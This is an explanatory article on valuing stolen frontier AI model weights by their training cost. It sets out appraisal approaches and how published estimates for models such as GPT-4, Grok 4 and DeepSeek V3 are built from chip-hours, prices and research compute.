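# Training cost as a measure of what stolen frontier model weights are worth

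## What does it mean to value stolen weights by what they cost to replace?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the working model, so someone who copies the weights of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 has, for most purposes, GPT-4. The companies that build frontier models (models that are at or near the highest capability when released) mostly keep their weights secret, and security researchers have studied who might try to steal them and how. Part of that work is judging what the weights are worth. Almost nobody sells them, so people who assess the risk often use the estimated cost of the model's training run instead of a sale price. That cost is between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars.

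Appraisers have long valued assets by what they cost to replace. When they can't find a sale price for a factory or in-house software, they estimate what it would cost to build another. The method relies on certain conditions, which fit some thieves much better than others.

### What weights are, and what a thief takes

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the multipliers in that calculation, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, before training, which then sets the weights.

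The weights begin as random numbers and the output begins as noise. In pre-training, the first large pass over data, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next, and computes a single number, the loss, for how wrong the predictions were. For each weight it then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and adjusts:

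new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training is all the training that follows. In fine-tuning, the developer runs the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pre-training and post-training change the same weights, so a thief who copies the finished file gets the results of both.

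The file is large but manageable. RAND (2024), in a report on how to protect weights, estimated that frontier models need terabytes of storage. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection could transfer out of a building in about four and a half hours. RAND's researchers considered the size helpful to defenders because such a large transfer is easier to notice. The architecture contains far less information, and an engineer can memorize it.

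When a thief copies model weights, the developer still has the original, can keep serving customers, and may not know about the theft. When a machine is stolen, replacement cost is what the victim has to spend to replace it, but a developer whose weights are copied has nothing to rebuild. The developer loses exclusivity, because a rival may offer the same model and people the developer would have refused can now use it without supervision. For stolen weights, replacement cost therefore measures what the thief avoided spending.

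The owner can't regain exclusivity, either. After a public leak, anyone can download another copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

### Three ways to value an intangible asset

Professional appraisers share a rulebook, the *International Valuation Standards* (2024) of the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), an independent non-profit. The 2024 edition took effect on 31 January 2025. IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft for Consultation 2026* (2026) schedules the next edition for publication in January 2027, with effect from January 2028. The current standards describe three approaches that appraisers can apply to buildings, machines and intangible assets (identifiable, non-monetary things without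 physical substance).

The market approach values an asset from the prices of identical or similar assets. For intangibles, IVSC tells appraisers to use it only where there have been arm's-length sales of something similar at about the right date, and where they know enough about those sales to adjust for differences. Its examples are broadcast spectrum, internet domain names and taxi licences, which, unlike frontier weights, are sold on their own and resemble one another. Developers of frontier models generally keep the file and sell access through an online interface, because a customer who had the file could serve the model to everybody else. Some developers publish their weights for free, but a price of zero for a public model is weak evidence of what a secret one is worth. When one AI company buys another, the purchase price also covers staff, chips and customers, so it isn't a price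 for the weights alone. If there is a black market in stolen weights, its prices aren't published.

Under the income approach, value is the present worth of the income, cash flow or cost savings that the asset will bring. IVSC describes this as the most common approach for intangibles and names technology among its usual subjects. One of its methods, relief from royalty, asks what the owner would otherwise have to pay somebody else for a licence. Another, the with-and-without method, forecasts the same business twice, once with the asset and once without it, and adds up the discounted differences:

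value = sum over years *t* of (profit with asset − profit without asset) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

Valuing weights by the income they will produce is hard even for the legitimate owner. A chatbot subscription also pays for servers, engineers and a brand, so the appraiser has to separate the weights' share from the rest. To estimate their value to a thief, the appraiser has to guess what the thief will do with them, and a thief who wants the model for espionage or sabotage has no revenue to forecast.

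That leaves the cost approach, which estimates what it would cost to make or obtain the asset now and then deducts for obsolescence. For intangibles, IVSC reserves it for cases where no other approach works satisfactorily, and mentions software that a firm wrote for its own use and can't market. It gives the approach significant weight where buyers could legally recreate something about as useful, and could do so fast enough that none of them would pay much extra to have the asset immediately. A frontier training run takes months and needs chips that few organisations have, so the speed condition looks doubtful. The appeal of using cost is more practical, since an outsider can estimate it from a rough idea of how many chips a developer used and for how long.

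These rules were not written for theft. IVSC defines an asset as a right to an economic benefit, and a thief has the benefit without the right. It defines market value by an exchange between a willing buyer and a willing seller, and a theft has no seller. The closest fit is IVSC's investment value, which is the worth of an asset to a particular owner or prospective owner, given that party's aims. The investment value of a set of weights therefore depends on who holds them.

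### Reproduction cost, replacement cost and avoided cost

"What the weights cost" can mean several things, and the differences between them are large.

Reproduction cost is the cost of making an exact copy of an asset by repeating the original work. Replacement cost is today's cost of obtaining something equally useful by the cheapest route. Avoided cost is what a particular thief would have spent without the theft. All three differ from historical cost, which is what the developer paid.

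Suppose a developer spent $100 million training a model two years ago. Chip time has become cheaper since then, so the same run with the same data and recipe would now cost $70 million. Training methods have also improved, and a competent company starting today could get an equally good model for $20 million. Three thieves then steal the weights. The first is a rival company that was about to spend the $20 million. The second is a fraud gang that would never have trained a model and would have paid $50,000 to rent a weaker one. The third is a state laboratory with poor access to chips and inexperienced staff, which was ready to spend $150 million for an equally good model.

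| Measure | Amount in the example |
|---|---|
| Historical cost to the developer | $100 million |
| Reproduction cost | $70 million |
| Replacement cost | $20 million |
| Avoided cost, rival company | $20 million |
| Avoided cost, fraud gang | $50,000 |
| Avoided cost, state laboratory | $150 million |

The file is the same in every row, but the avoided cost depends on who steals it. It can be far below replacement cost, as it is for the gang, or well above it, as it is for the laboratory, because replacement cost assumes a typical builder and the thief may not be one.

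Reproduction cost is a slightly odd idea for weights, because a second run with the same recipe would usually give different numbers. Training starts from random values, and large clusters of chips don't always round in the same order. Hardly anyone would mind the difference, since users care about what the model can do. IVSC likewise observes that software generally gets its value from its function rather than its exact code, which is why appraisers of intangibles mostly use replacement cost. They use reproduction cost when only a replica will do. This is the case for some thieves, since someone looking for inputs that make a particular deployed model misbehave would much rather have that model than an equally capable one.

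IVSC says a replacement cost should include labour, materials and overheads. It also permits a profit margin and the opportunity cost of going without the asset while someone builds it. Published training-cost figures are narrower, since they mostly cover the final training run that produced the released model and leave out the experiments that prepared for it. They are also historical. IVSC lets an appraiser start from the maker's actual spending, but with adjustments for later price changes and for any unusual costs that someone building an equivalent would not incur. A training-cost figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is therefore a starting point for calculating that model's replacement cost.

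IVSC's glossary has no entry for avoided cost. The closest methods are relief-from-royalty and with-and-without, which both belong to the income approach, where cost savings count as a benefit. Saying that a thief "saves" the cost of training is a with-and-without claim, so it requires an account of what the thief would have done if the theft had failed. Using the developer's training cost without such an account assumes that the thief would have done what the developer did.

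### Why replacement cost is a ceiling for a buyer who could build

The cost approach rests on the principle of substitution, which holds that a buyer who could build or buy an equivalent will not pay more for an asset than the equivalent costs. Let *R* be the cost of an equivalent model and *U* the value to the buyer of having the model at all. The buyer will pay at most the smaller of *R* and *U*.

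If *R* is $20 million, a company that expects to earn $500 million from the model will pay no more than $20 million for the weights, because it could earn the same $500 million by building the model itself. A company that expects to earn $5 million will pay no more than $5 million. Replacement cost limits what the first company will pay but doesn't affect the second, and it doesn't set a minimum price for either.

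The same reasoning applies to a thief who could have built the model. The rival company in the example may profit greatly from the stolen weights, but it would have profited about as much from its own, so the theft itself leaves it $20 million better off.

IVSC makes an exception for "undue time, inconvenience, risk or other factors", which matters a great deal for frontier models. Suppose the rival could build its equivalent for $20 million, but would need six months and lose $10 million in business each month. It would then pay up to $80 million for the file, including $60 million to avoid the delay. For a thief who lacks the chips or people to build an equivalent at any price, the principle sets no upper limit. The weights' value to that thief depends on what the thief can do with them, and the developer's training bill has little bearing on it.

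Security writers tend to cite the training cost as the least that the weights could be worth, and add that the real value must be higher. The principle of substitution treats that cost as a maximum, so their claim needs some other argument.

### Training cost in writing on model theft

RAND's 2024 report uses training cost as a reason to guard weights. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. The report describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms, computing power and other resources. To explain why they focused on weights rather than source code or training data, Nevo and his co-authors cited the cost of the computing used in training, a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both figures came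 from Stanford University's AI Index for 2024. They compared these sums with the cost of using a model once somebody has it, which they estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

The researchers argue that the weights need guarding because making them takes money, data and skill that few have, while running them takes very little. The two dollar figures show how high the barrier to making them is. The researchers don't appraise the weights at $78 million or any other sum in this argument, and it would still hold if the figures were off by a factor of three.

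Nevo went further when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him about the report, in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He gave the same two figures and concluded that someone who gets the weights directly will "bypass at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably a lot more in practice, because the direct training cost leaves out talent and infrastructure. This is the plainest statement of the floor claim. Neither figure alone reaches hundreds of millions; one is $78 million and the other is just under $200 million. He may have been allowing for growth, since he also said that costs were rising rapidly. "Bypass" describes an avoided cost, which fits a thief who would otherwise have trained a frontier model but not the fraud gang.

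Nevo gave the sum little importance. Rodriguez asked him whether the value of stolen weights is limited, since a better model will soon come along. Nevo answered that it depends on what the attacker wants. He thought the model's age matters in a competition between countries, though a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. His main worry was that somebody would use a dangerous model to do something terrible, and it makes no difference to that use if the developer has a more capable model a few months later. Harm of that kind has no particular relation to what the developer paid for chips.

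In more technical work, a training-cost figure may appear only as background. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a model's secrets from physical traces such as power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. To explain the motive for such attacks, it cites an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, a single number for two models of different generations. It says that a successful thief can reproduce what the model does without bearing the original development costs. That is true, but it could lead readers to equate the thief's gain with the developer's historical spending, the $100 million row of the table above. The survey doesn't estimate what an equivalent model would cost at the time of the theft or consider what the thief would have done without the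 stolen one. These omissions are understandable, since the survey is about hardware and the passage serves only as motivation.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on a different kind of theft, in which the attacker sends many inputs to a model available as a service, records the answers and trains an imitation on them without ever obtaining the weights. Whether this is worth doing depends on whether it costs less than making a model honestly, which is the principle of substitution seen from the thief's side. Some earlier researchers had reported what they paid for their queries but left out the cost of training the imitation and of finding a suitable architecture and settings for it. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, estimating what it actually costs to create a model from scratch was still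 an open question, which makes it difficult to say whether an attack was cheap or expensive compared with the model it copied. The attacks they reviewed were on image classifiers, most of them far smaller than any frontier language model.

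## Where do published training-cost figures come from, and why do they differ?

The $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra that RAND cited are outside estimates. Stanford's AI Index team produced them with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power, money and data going into AI. Soon afterwards, researchers from the same two organisations put GPT-4 at $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Most of the difference comes from the hourly chip price used in each set of estimates.

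*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025) explains both sets of figures. Epoch AI still uses the paper's main method for the cost figures in its public database of models.

### Counting chip-hours

Nearly every estimate multiplies chip time by a price. The chips are specialised processors, usually Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs, and their time is measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Some developers publish their chip-hours. Meta, for example, reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for the largest version of Llama 2. Otherwise, an estimator can multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run, if both have leaked or can be guessed.

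When neither is known, the estimator works backwards from the amount of arithmetic in the run. The unit for that is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert it into chip time like this:

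chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and it is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. For pre-training on one type of Nvidia chip, Denain and Wu assumed utilization between 15% and 35%. That range alone changes the cost estimate by a factor of more than two, even at a fixed price for computing.

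Hard data on training costs, and on the inputs used to estimate them, is scarce. According to its documentation, Epoch AI's database lists 3,731 models. It has an estimate of training FLOP for 38% of them, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and a utilization figure for 2%. It has a cost figure for only 225 models, or 6%.

### What a chip-hour costs an owner

A developer that owns its chips still has them when training ends, but they are worth less. Cottier and colleagues add that loss of value to the cost of electricity to get the run's amortized cost.

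Some published estimates start with the purchase price of the hardware, including servers and networking. Adding the server multiplies the chip's price by about 1.64 on average, and adding the network multiplies the result by 1.23. An A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 therefore cost about $30,000 in a working cluster.

Next comes depreciation. New chips give more computing per dollar each year, so old ones lose value even if they never break. Cottier and colleagues took the rate of improvement from earlier work on GPU prices, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and a little over half after two:

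value at start of run = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The last step works out how much of the remaining value the run uses up:

amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start of run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, so the cost of a chip-year under the formula is about 32% of the chip's starting value. This slightly overstates the cost of a long run, because a chip loses 28% of its value over a full year. The approximation is convenient because it requires only the total chip-hours, which an estimator may know without knowing how many chips ran or for how long.

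Electricity is a separate calculation:

energy cost = price per kWh × rated power in kW × average share of rated power × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues set the overhead for cooling and power distribution at a factor of 1.1 for the largest data-centre owners and 1.25 for others. Energy averaged only 9% of the amortized cost of a final run. The chips made up 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between servers 17%.

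The method excludes the costs of the building, the people who run it, maintenance, and interest on money borrowed to buy the chips. It also assumes the owner has a good use for the chips after the run ends.

### What it costs to rent or buy the chips

The cloud-price cost is much easier to calculate. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by what a cloud company charges for one, though choosing which price to use still takes some judgment. Cottier and colleagues used prices from the provider each model's developer most likely used (Microsoft for OpenAI, Google for Google's own laboratories), as of a date shortly before training. They chose the rate for a three-year commitment because providers they asked for quotes were willing to go well below their list prices.

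Someone who has no chips and can't rent any would have to buy the whole cluster. The acquisition cost is the number of chips multiplied by the full purchase price of each, including its share of servers and networking. This cost is the same whether the training run lasts one day or three years.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip, with its server and networking, is worth $30,000 when the run begins.

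| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware | $30,000 × (21.6 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 | about $24 million |
| Cloud price | 21.6 million × $2 | about $43 million |
| Acquisition | 10,000 × $30,000 | $300 million |

Electricity would add roughly $2 million to the first row, if each chip with its servers and cooling draws about 1.3 kilowatts and power costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour. That would bring the owner's cost to about $1.20 per chip-hour, while a renter pays $2. The rental price is higher because the owner wants a profit and has to recover most of what the amortized method leaves out, such as the building, staff, interest and hours when nobody rents the chips.

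The first row depends on the age of the chips. If the developer had bought them one year before the run at $30,000 each, they would be worth about $21,700 each at the start, and the hardware charge would fall from $24 million to $17 million. The depreciation rate matters less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Depreciating the chips at that rate would raise the $24 million charge to $29 million.

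### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

GPT-4's estimated training cost is $40 million with the hardware amortized and $78 million at cloud prices, while buying the hardware would cost $800 million. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-price estimates were about twice the amortized ones on average across the models they studied. They prefer the amortized figure for frontier models because large developers usually own their chips or have private deals, and so pay less than the public rate.

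The $800 million is twenty times the amortized cost, compared with about twelve times in the worked example. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, reportedly on A100s, which came out in 2020. The chips had already lost a good part of their value by then, which lowers the amortized cost but not the original purchase price. Cottier and colleagues suggest using acquisition cost to judge barriers to entry and financial risk. It shows how much capital a newcomer would need, but most of that capital would remain after the run as used chips.

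Gemini Ultra cost $191 million at cloud prices, more than six times its amortized cost of $30 million. GPT-4's amortized cost was higher than Gemini Ultra's, but its cost at cloud prices was less than half as much, so which model was more expensive depends on the method.

Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, which it designs for itself and doesn't sell. TPUs have a public rental price but no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what one costs Google. For the TPU v4, the 2021 version, they estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an Nvidia chip of the same performance. They considered the first figure too low, since it leaves out the cost of designing the chip, and the second too high, since it includes a chip seller's markup, so they took the geometric mean, about $5,200. Using the high figure instead would bring Gemini Ultra's amortized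 cost to around $70 million, still far below the $191 million estimate based on rental prices. The rental-based estimate is higher because customers pay Google's price for TPU time, while Google pays something near production cost.

These figures tend to be repeated without their original labels. The blog Smart AI Trends (2026) charts GPT-4 at $78 million, Gemini Ultra at $191 million and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, and describes the costs in a caption as reflecting "compute, hardware, and R&D inputs". The cloud-price method counts only chip time and leaves out research.

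### How far off the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues ran a simulation that varied all the uncertain inputs together. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range for amortized cost was 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. For models trained on TPUs, it was 0.2 to 5 times, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's cloud-price cost falls within the range for its amortized cost, but Gemini Ultra's falls outside, which fits the explanation that Google's own cost differs from the price a customer would pay.

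They could compare their estimates with real spending for only two models. One was BLOOM, which a large research collaboration trained with a public grant. They inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million from the size of the grant and the final training run's share of the project's energy use. Their cloud-price estimate was $2 million and their amortized estimate was under $1 million. The other was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta's logbook recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate was $1.5 million and the amortized estimate was $0.7 million.

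The amortized and cloud-price methods each came closer once, and the amortized figure was too low both times. Two runs costing a million or two are weak evidence for estimates in the hundreds of millions, but they give some reason to think that a careful outsider who knows the chip-hours will estimate the cost to within a factor of about three.

### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

For newer models, even the chip-hours are uncertain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training duration, dataset size and number of weights for several of their largest systems. The $78 million figure came from the 2024 edition, but the research and development chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs. It covers computing, data centres, energy and emissions instead.

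Epoch AI has published two very different figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) speaks of "around $200 million" for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. The other figure, reportedly $400 million, belongs to a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, for which Epoch AI used these ranges:

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
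|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. Multiplying them gives roughly $390 million, close to the reported $400 million. If the inputs vary independently and each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the 80% range for the product is about $205 million to $750 million. The $200 million figure falls just below this range.

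The higher figure is the better one to use. The $200 million appears in a passage about proportions, where Epoch AI was explaining that new post-training methods could match a $200 million pre-training run with a $20 million one, and it seems to have wanted a round number. In a footnote to that sentence, Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5's to be similar but slightly lower.

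Denain and Wu's total also suggests that Epoch AI used a figure of about $390 million for GPT-4.5. They put the final training runs of all the models in the 2024 breakdown at about $500 million together. The largest of the other models was probably GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI's range is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run in the middle of that range would cost just under $40 million at 35% utilization and $2.12 an hour. If GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, about $110 million is left for GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, the early reasoning models and some smaller ones, which seems about right. If it cost $200 million, the others would have to account for $300 million. The total isn't independent evidence of what OpenAI paid, because it rests on the same guesses about GPT-4.5's cluster.

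The training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the most expensive for which Epoch AI has published a detailed calculation. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours and priced them both ways. Renting at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour came to $490 million, as did depreciation plus electricity. For models from 2015 to 2023, the rental estimate was on average about twice the ownership estimate, but this gap depends on supply and demand in the rental market. One likely reason it disappeared for Grok 4 is that by 2025 an H100 rented for about $2 an hour, which may have been little more than it cost to own one.

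Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right. Epoch AI inferred the chip-hours from what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it described xAI's public statements as often vague. If the true number was half as large, both methods would give $245 million.

Not every leading model costs this much to train. In its list of the largest models, Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". The model was one of the best available when Anthropic released it in June 2024. A developer's own statement is better evidence than an outside guess about chips, but this one is vague and leaves out how Anthropic priced its computing.

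### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released, and found that amortized cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Their earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), gave the same rate from 45 models (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Costs based on cloud prices grew 2.5 times a year. The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects all models alike, such as a poor depreciation rate, changes every estimate by the same proportion and doesn't affect the growth rate. The rate did depend on which models were included, and rose to about 3 times a year when those trained on TPUs were left out.

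Cottier and colleagues forecast that the cost of a training run will reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027, which is consistent with growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. The ends of the interval for that growth rate give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion. In an April 2024 interview that they cite, Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that same year.

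Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, above the record of about $310 million that the trend predicted for July 2025. The known record has hardly changed since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date, in 2023 dollars, and finds that the record grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Over three years and four months, that is about 2.0 times a year, the bottom of the interval. It implies a record of around $400 million, compared with the roughly $740 million the trend predicted.

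Unless a much larger estimate appears soon, the forecast will have been too high for the runs whose cost outsiders can estimate. The shortfall could be due to missing data. The record cost rises only when someone has enough information to estimate a new one, and the developers most likely to have spent a billion dollars are among those that stopped disclosing such information. An undated summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but larger undisclosed runs may exist.

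But developers also had a reason to use less computing for final runs. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 argued that OpenAI had used less for that model's final run than for GPT-4.5's because extra post-training on a smaller model was a cheaper way to improve it. Epoch AI also noted that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training computing. The company with the most expensive run may therefore not have the best model, which is the one a thief would usually want.

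*Trends in AI* gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. That is close to the result of dividing Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing used in frontier language models, 5 times a year since 2020, by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. But it doesn't fit the record since GPT-4. Growth of 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would have produced a training run of about $2.6 billion by July 2026, over six times what Poleg's chart implies. A projection from GPT-4's cost to a 2026 model will probably be wrong by a large factor, whichever rate is used.

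### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous low figure came from a developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and said that training had cost $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the cloud-price method, multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

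| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that the sum covers only the official training, and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

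The chip-hours behind the figure are believable, though some readers suspected the figure was too low. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which makes it far cheaper to train than its size suggests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing this in 2.664 million H800-hours requires a utilization of 23% to 35%, depending on which of the chip's peak speeds one uses. That is within the range Denain and Wu assume for the same chip.

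The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed market rental price, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At the worked example's price of $30,000 a chip, the amortized hardware cost would be about $3 million and the acquisition cost about $61 million. Either figure, or the one based on rental, could have been reported as the cost of training V3.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and much of the press attributed V3's $5.6 million to it. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek put R1's own figure at $294,000, or 147,000 H800-hours at the same assumed $2 an hour. This covers only the reinforcement learning and related work that DeepSeek added to its existing base version of V3. Anyone starting from scratch would have to train that base too, so the sum of the two published figures, about $5.9 million, is a better figure for R1's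 final training. DeepSeek also acknowledged in the paper's supplementary material that it owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

The argument then moved to DeepSeek's total spending. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. Amodei, in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He thought V3's low cost was roughly in line with the normal pace of improvement, and that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. He runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had an interest in the larger number. SemiAnalysis was estimating a private company's purchases from outside, and DeepSeek's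 two papers give no total to compare with its estimate.

Both sides could be right about their own figure. A company can own $500 million of chips and use a small part of them for two months, at a rental value of $5.6 million. The size of DeepSeek's fleet is still disputed, as is how much of it went into research for V3, which the published figure does not include. The fair comparison for V3's $5.6 million is GPT-4's $78 million, since both are the rental price of the chip-hours used in a final training run. Many commentators instead compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, but that spending covers many models and the computing needed to serve customers.

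## How much computing do those figures leave out?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 and the $78 million figure for GPT-4 each cover only the final training run. Developers also use computing for experiments, abandoned runs and models they never release. Research compute is the total of all this, including final runs but not the computing used to serve customers. In 2024, the best guess was that research compute was about twice the computing used in the final run. Newer estimates are between four and ten times the final run.

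### What developers run besides the final run

Testing every idea at full size would cost too much, so developers do most of their testing on small models. In a scaling experiment, engineers train a series of models of increasing size, plot the loss of each against the computing it used, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. A change to the data or architecture that helps at several small sizes will probably help at full size, but it may not, so developers also make larger trial runs, often called derisking runs, to check that the whole recipe works before they commit to it.

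Each test uses much less computing than the final run, but developers run many tests. Suppose a developer tries 200 settings, each using a thousandth of the final run's computing, makes three trial runs at a tenth each, and abandons one full-size run halfway. The settings tests use 20% of the final run's computing, the trial runs 30%, and the abandoned run 50%. Together they use as much computing as the final run, which doubles the total.

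Preparing data also takes computing. Developers use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for new models to learn from. They also test saved versions of a model for ability and safety, during training and afterwards. Post-training needs its own experiments and final run.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the computing used to develop the speech model Moshi. Design and tuning took 71%, while training the final models took less than 4%. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. In total, the project used more than 25 times the computing of its final training. A speech model may need more trial and error than one more text model, so a multiple of 25 is probably unusual.

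### Failures and restarts in OPT-175B

Meta published an unusually full record of one run, for OPT-175B, the GPT-3 replica it trained in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated total of more than 70 automatic ones over two months. At each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Over 100 servers were replaced in all, in a run that used 992 chips, or 124 servers if each held eight.

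The training was also unstable. At times the loss shot up instead of falling, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, reduce the step size and try again, losing the work done since that checkpoint. They also switched to a simpler method of adjusting the weights, found that progress soon stalled, and switched back.

*OPT-175B*, a set of online notes on the training run, compares the time the chips should have needed with the time the run took, and puts the useful share at 52% to 59%. The lower figure assumes the run lasted 63 days, as the logbook's dates suggest, and the higher one assumes 56, as Susan Zhang of Meta has said. Cottier and colleagues used $1.98 million as the true cost of OPT-175B. That figure is based on 793.5 hours, or 33 days, which seems to count only productive time. If Meta paid $2,500 an hour for the cluster throughout, the run cost between $3.4 million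 and $3.8 million.

Restarts probably account for much less of the missing computing today. Meta's later Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Software handled all but three of them without significant manual work. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the example of a chip that fails once in 50,000 hours, about the same rate as in Meta's run, and concludes that training can continue on far larger clusters if developers keep checkpoints in the chips' own memory. For recent models, most of the missing computing is therefore likely to be in separate runs.

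### The early estimate of about twice the final run

To estimate the computing used to develop a model, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the computing for the final training run by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. This raised GPT-4's amortized cost from $40 million for the final run to about $90 million in hardware for all of development. They based the range on four pieces of evidence.

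| Source | Evidence | Implied multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Computing for the smaller published sizes | at least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI systems as a whole | One part experiments to two parts training | about 1.5 |
| OPT-175B | Meta's own estimate of the total | about 2 |
| BLOOM | 63% of computing went to smaller models | about 2.7 |

Cottier and colleagues thought the GPT-3 figure was almost certainly too low, because it leaves out failures and other experiments. The Meta-wide figure is also on the low side, since "training" there includes some tuning and retraining. The top of the range reflects a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

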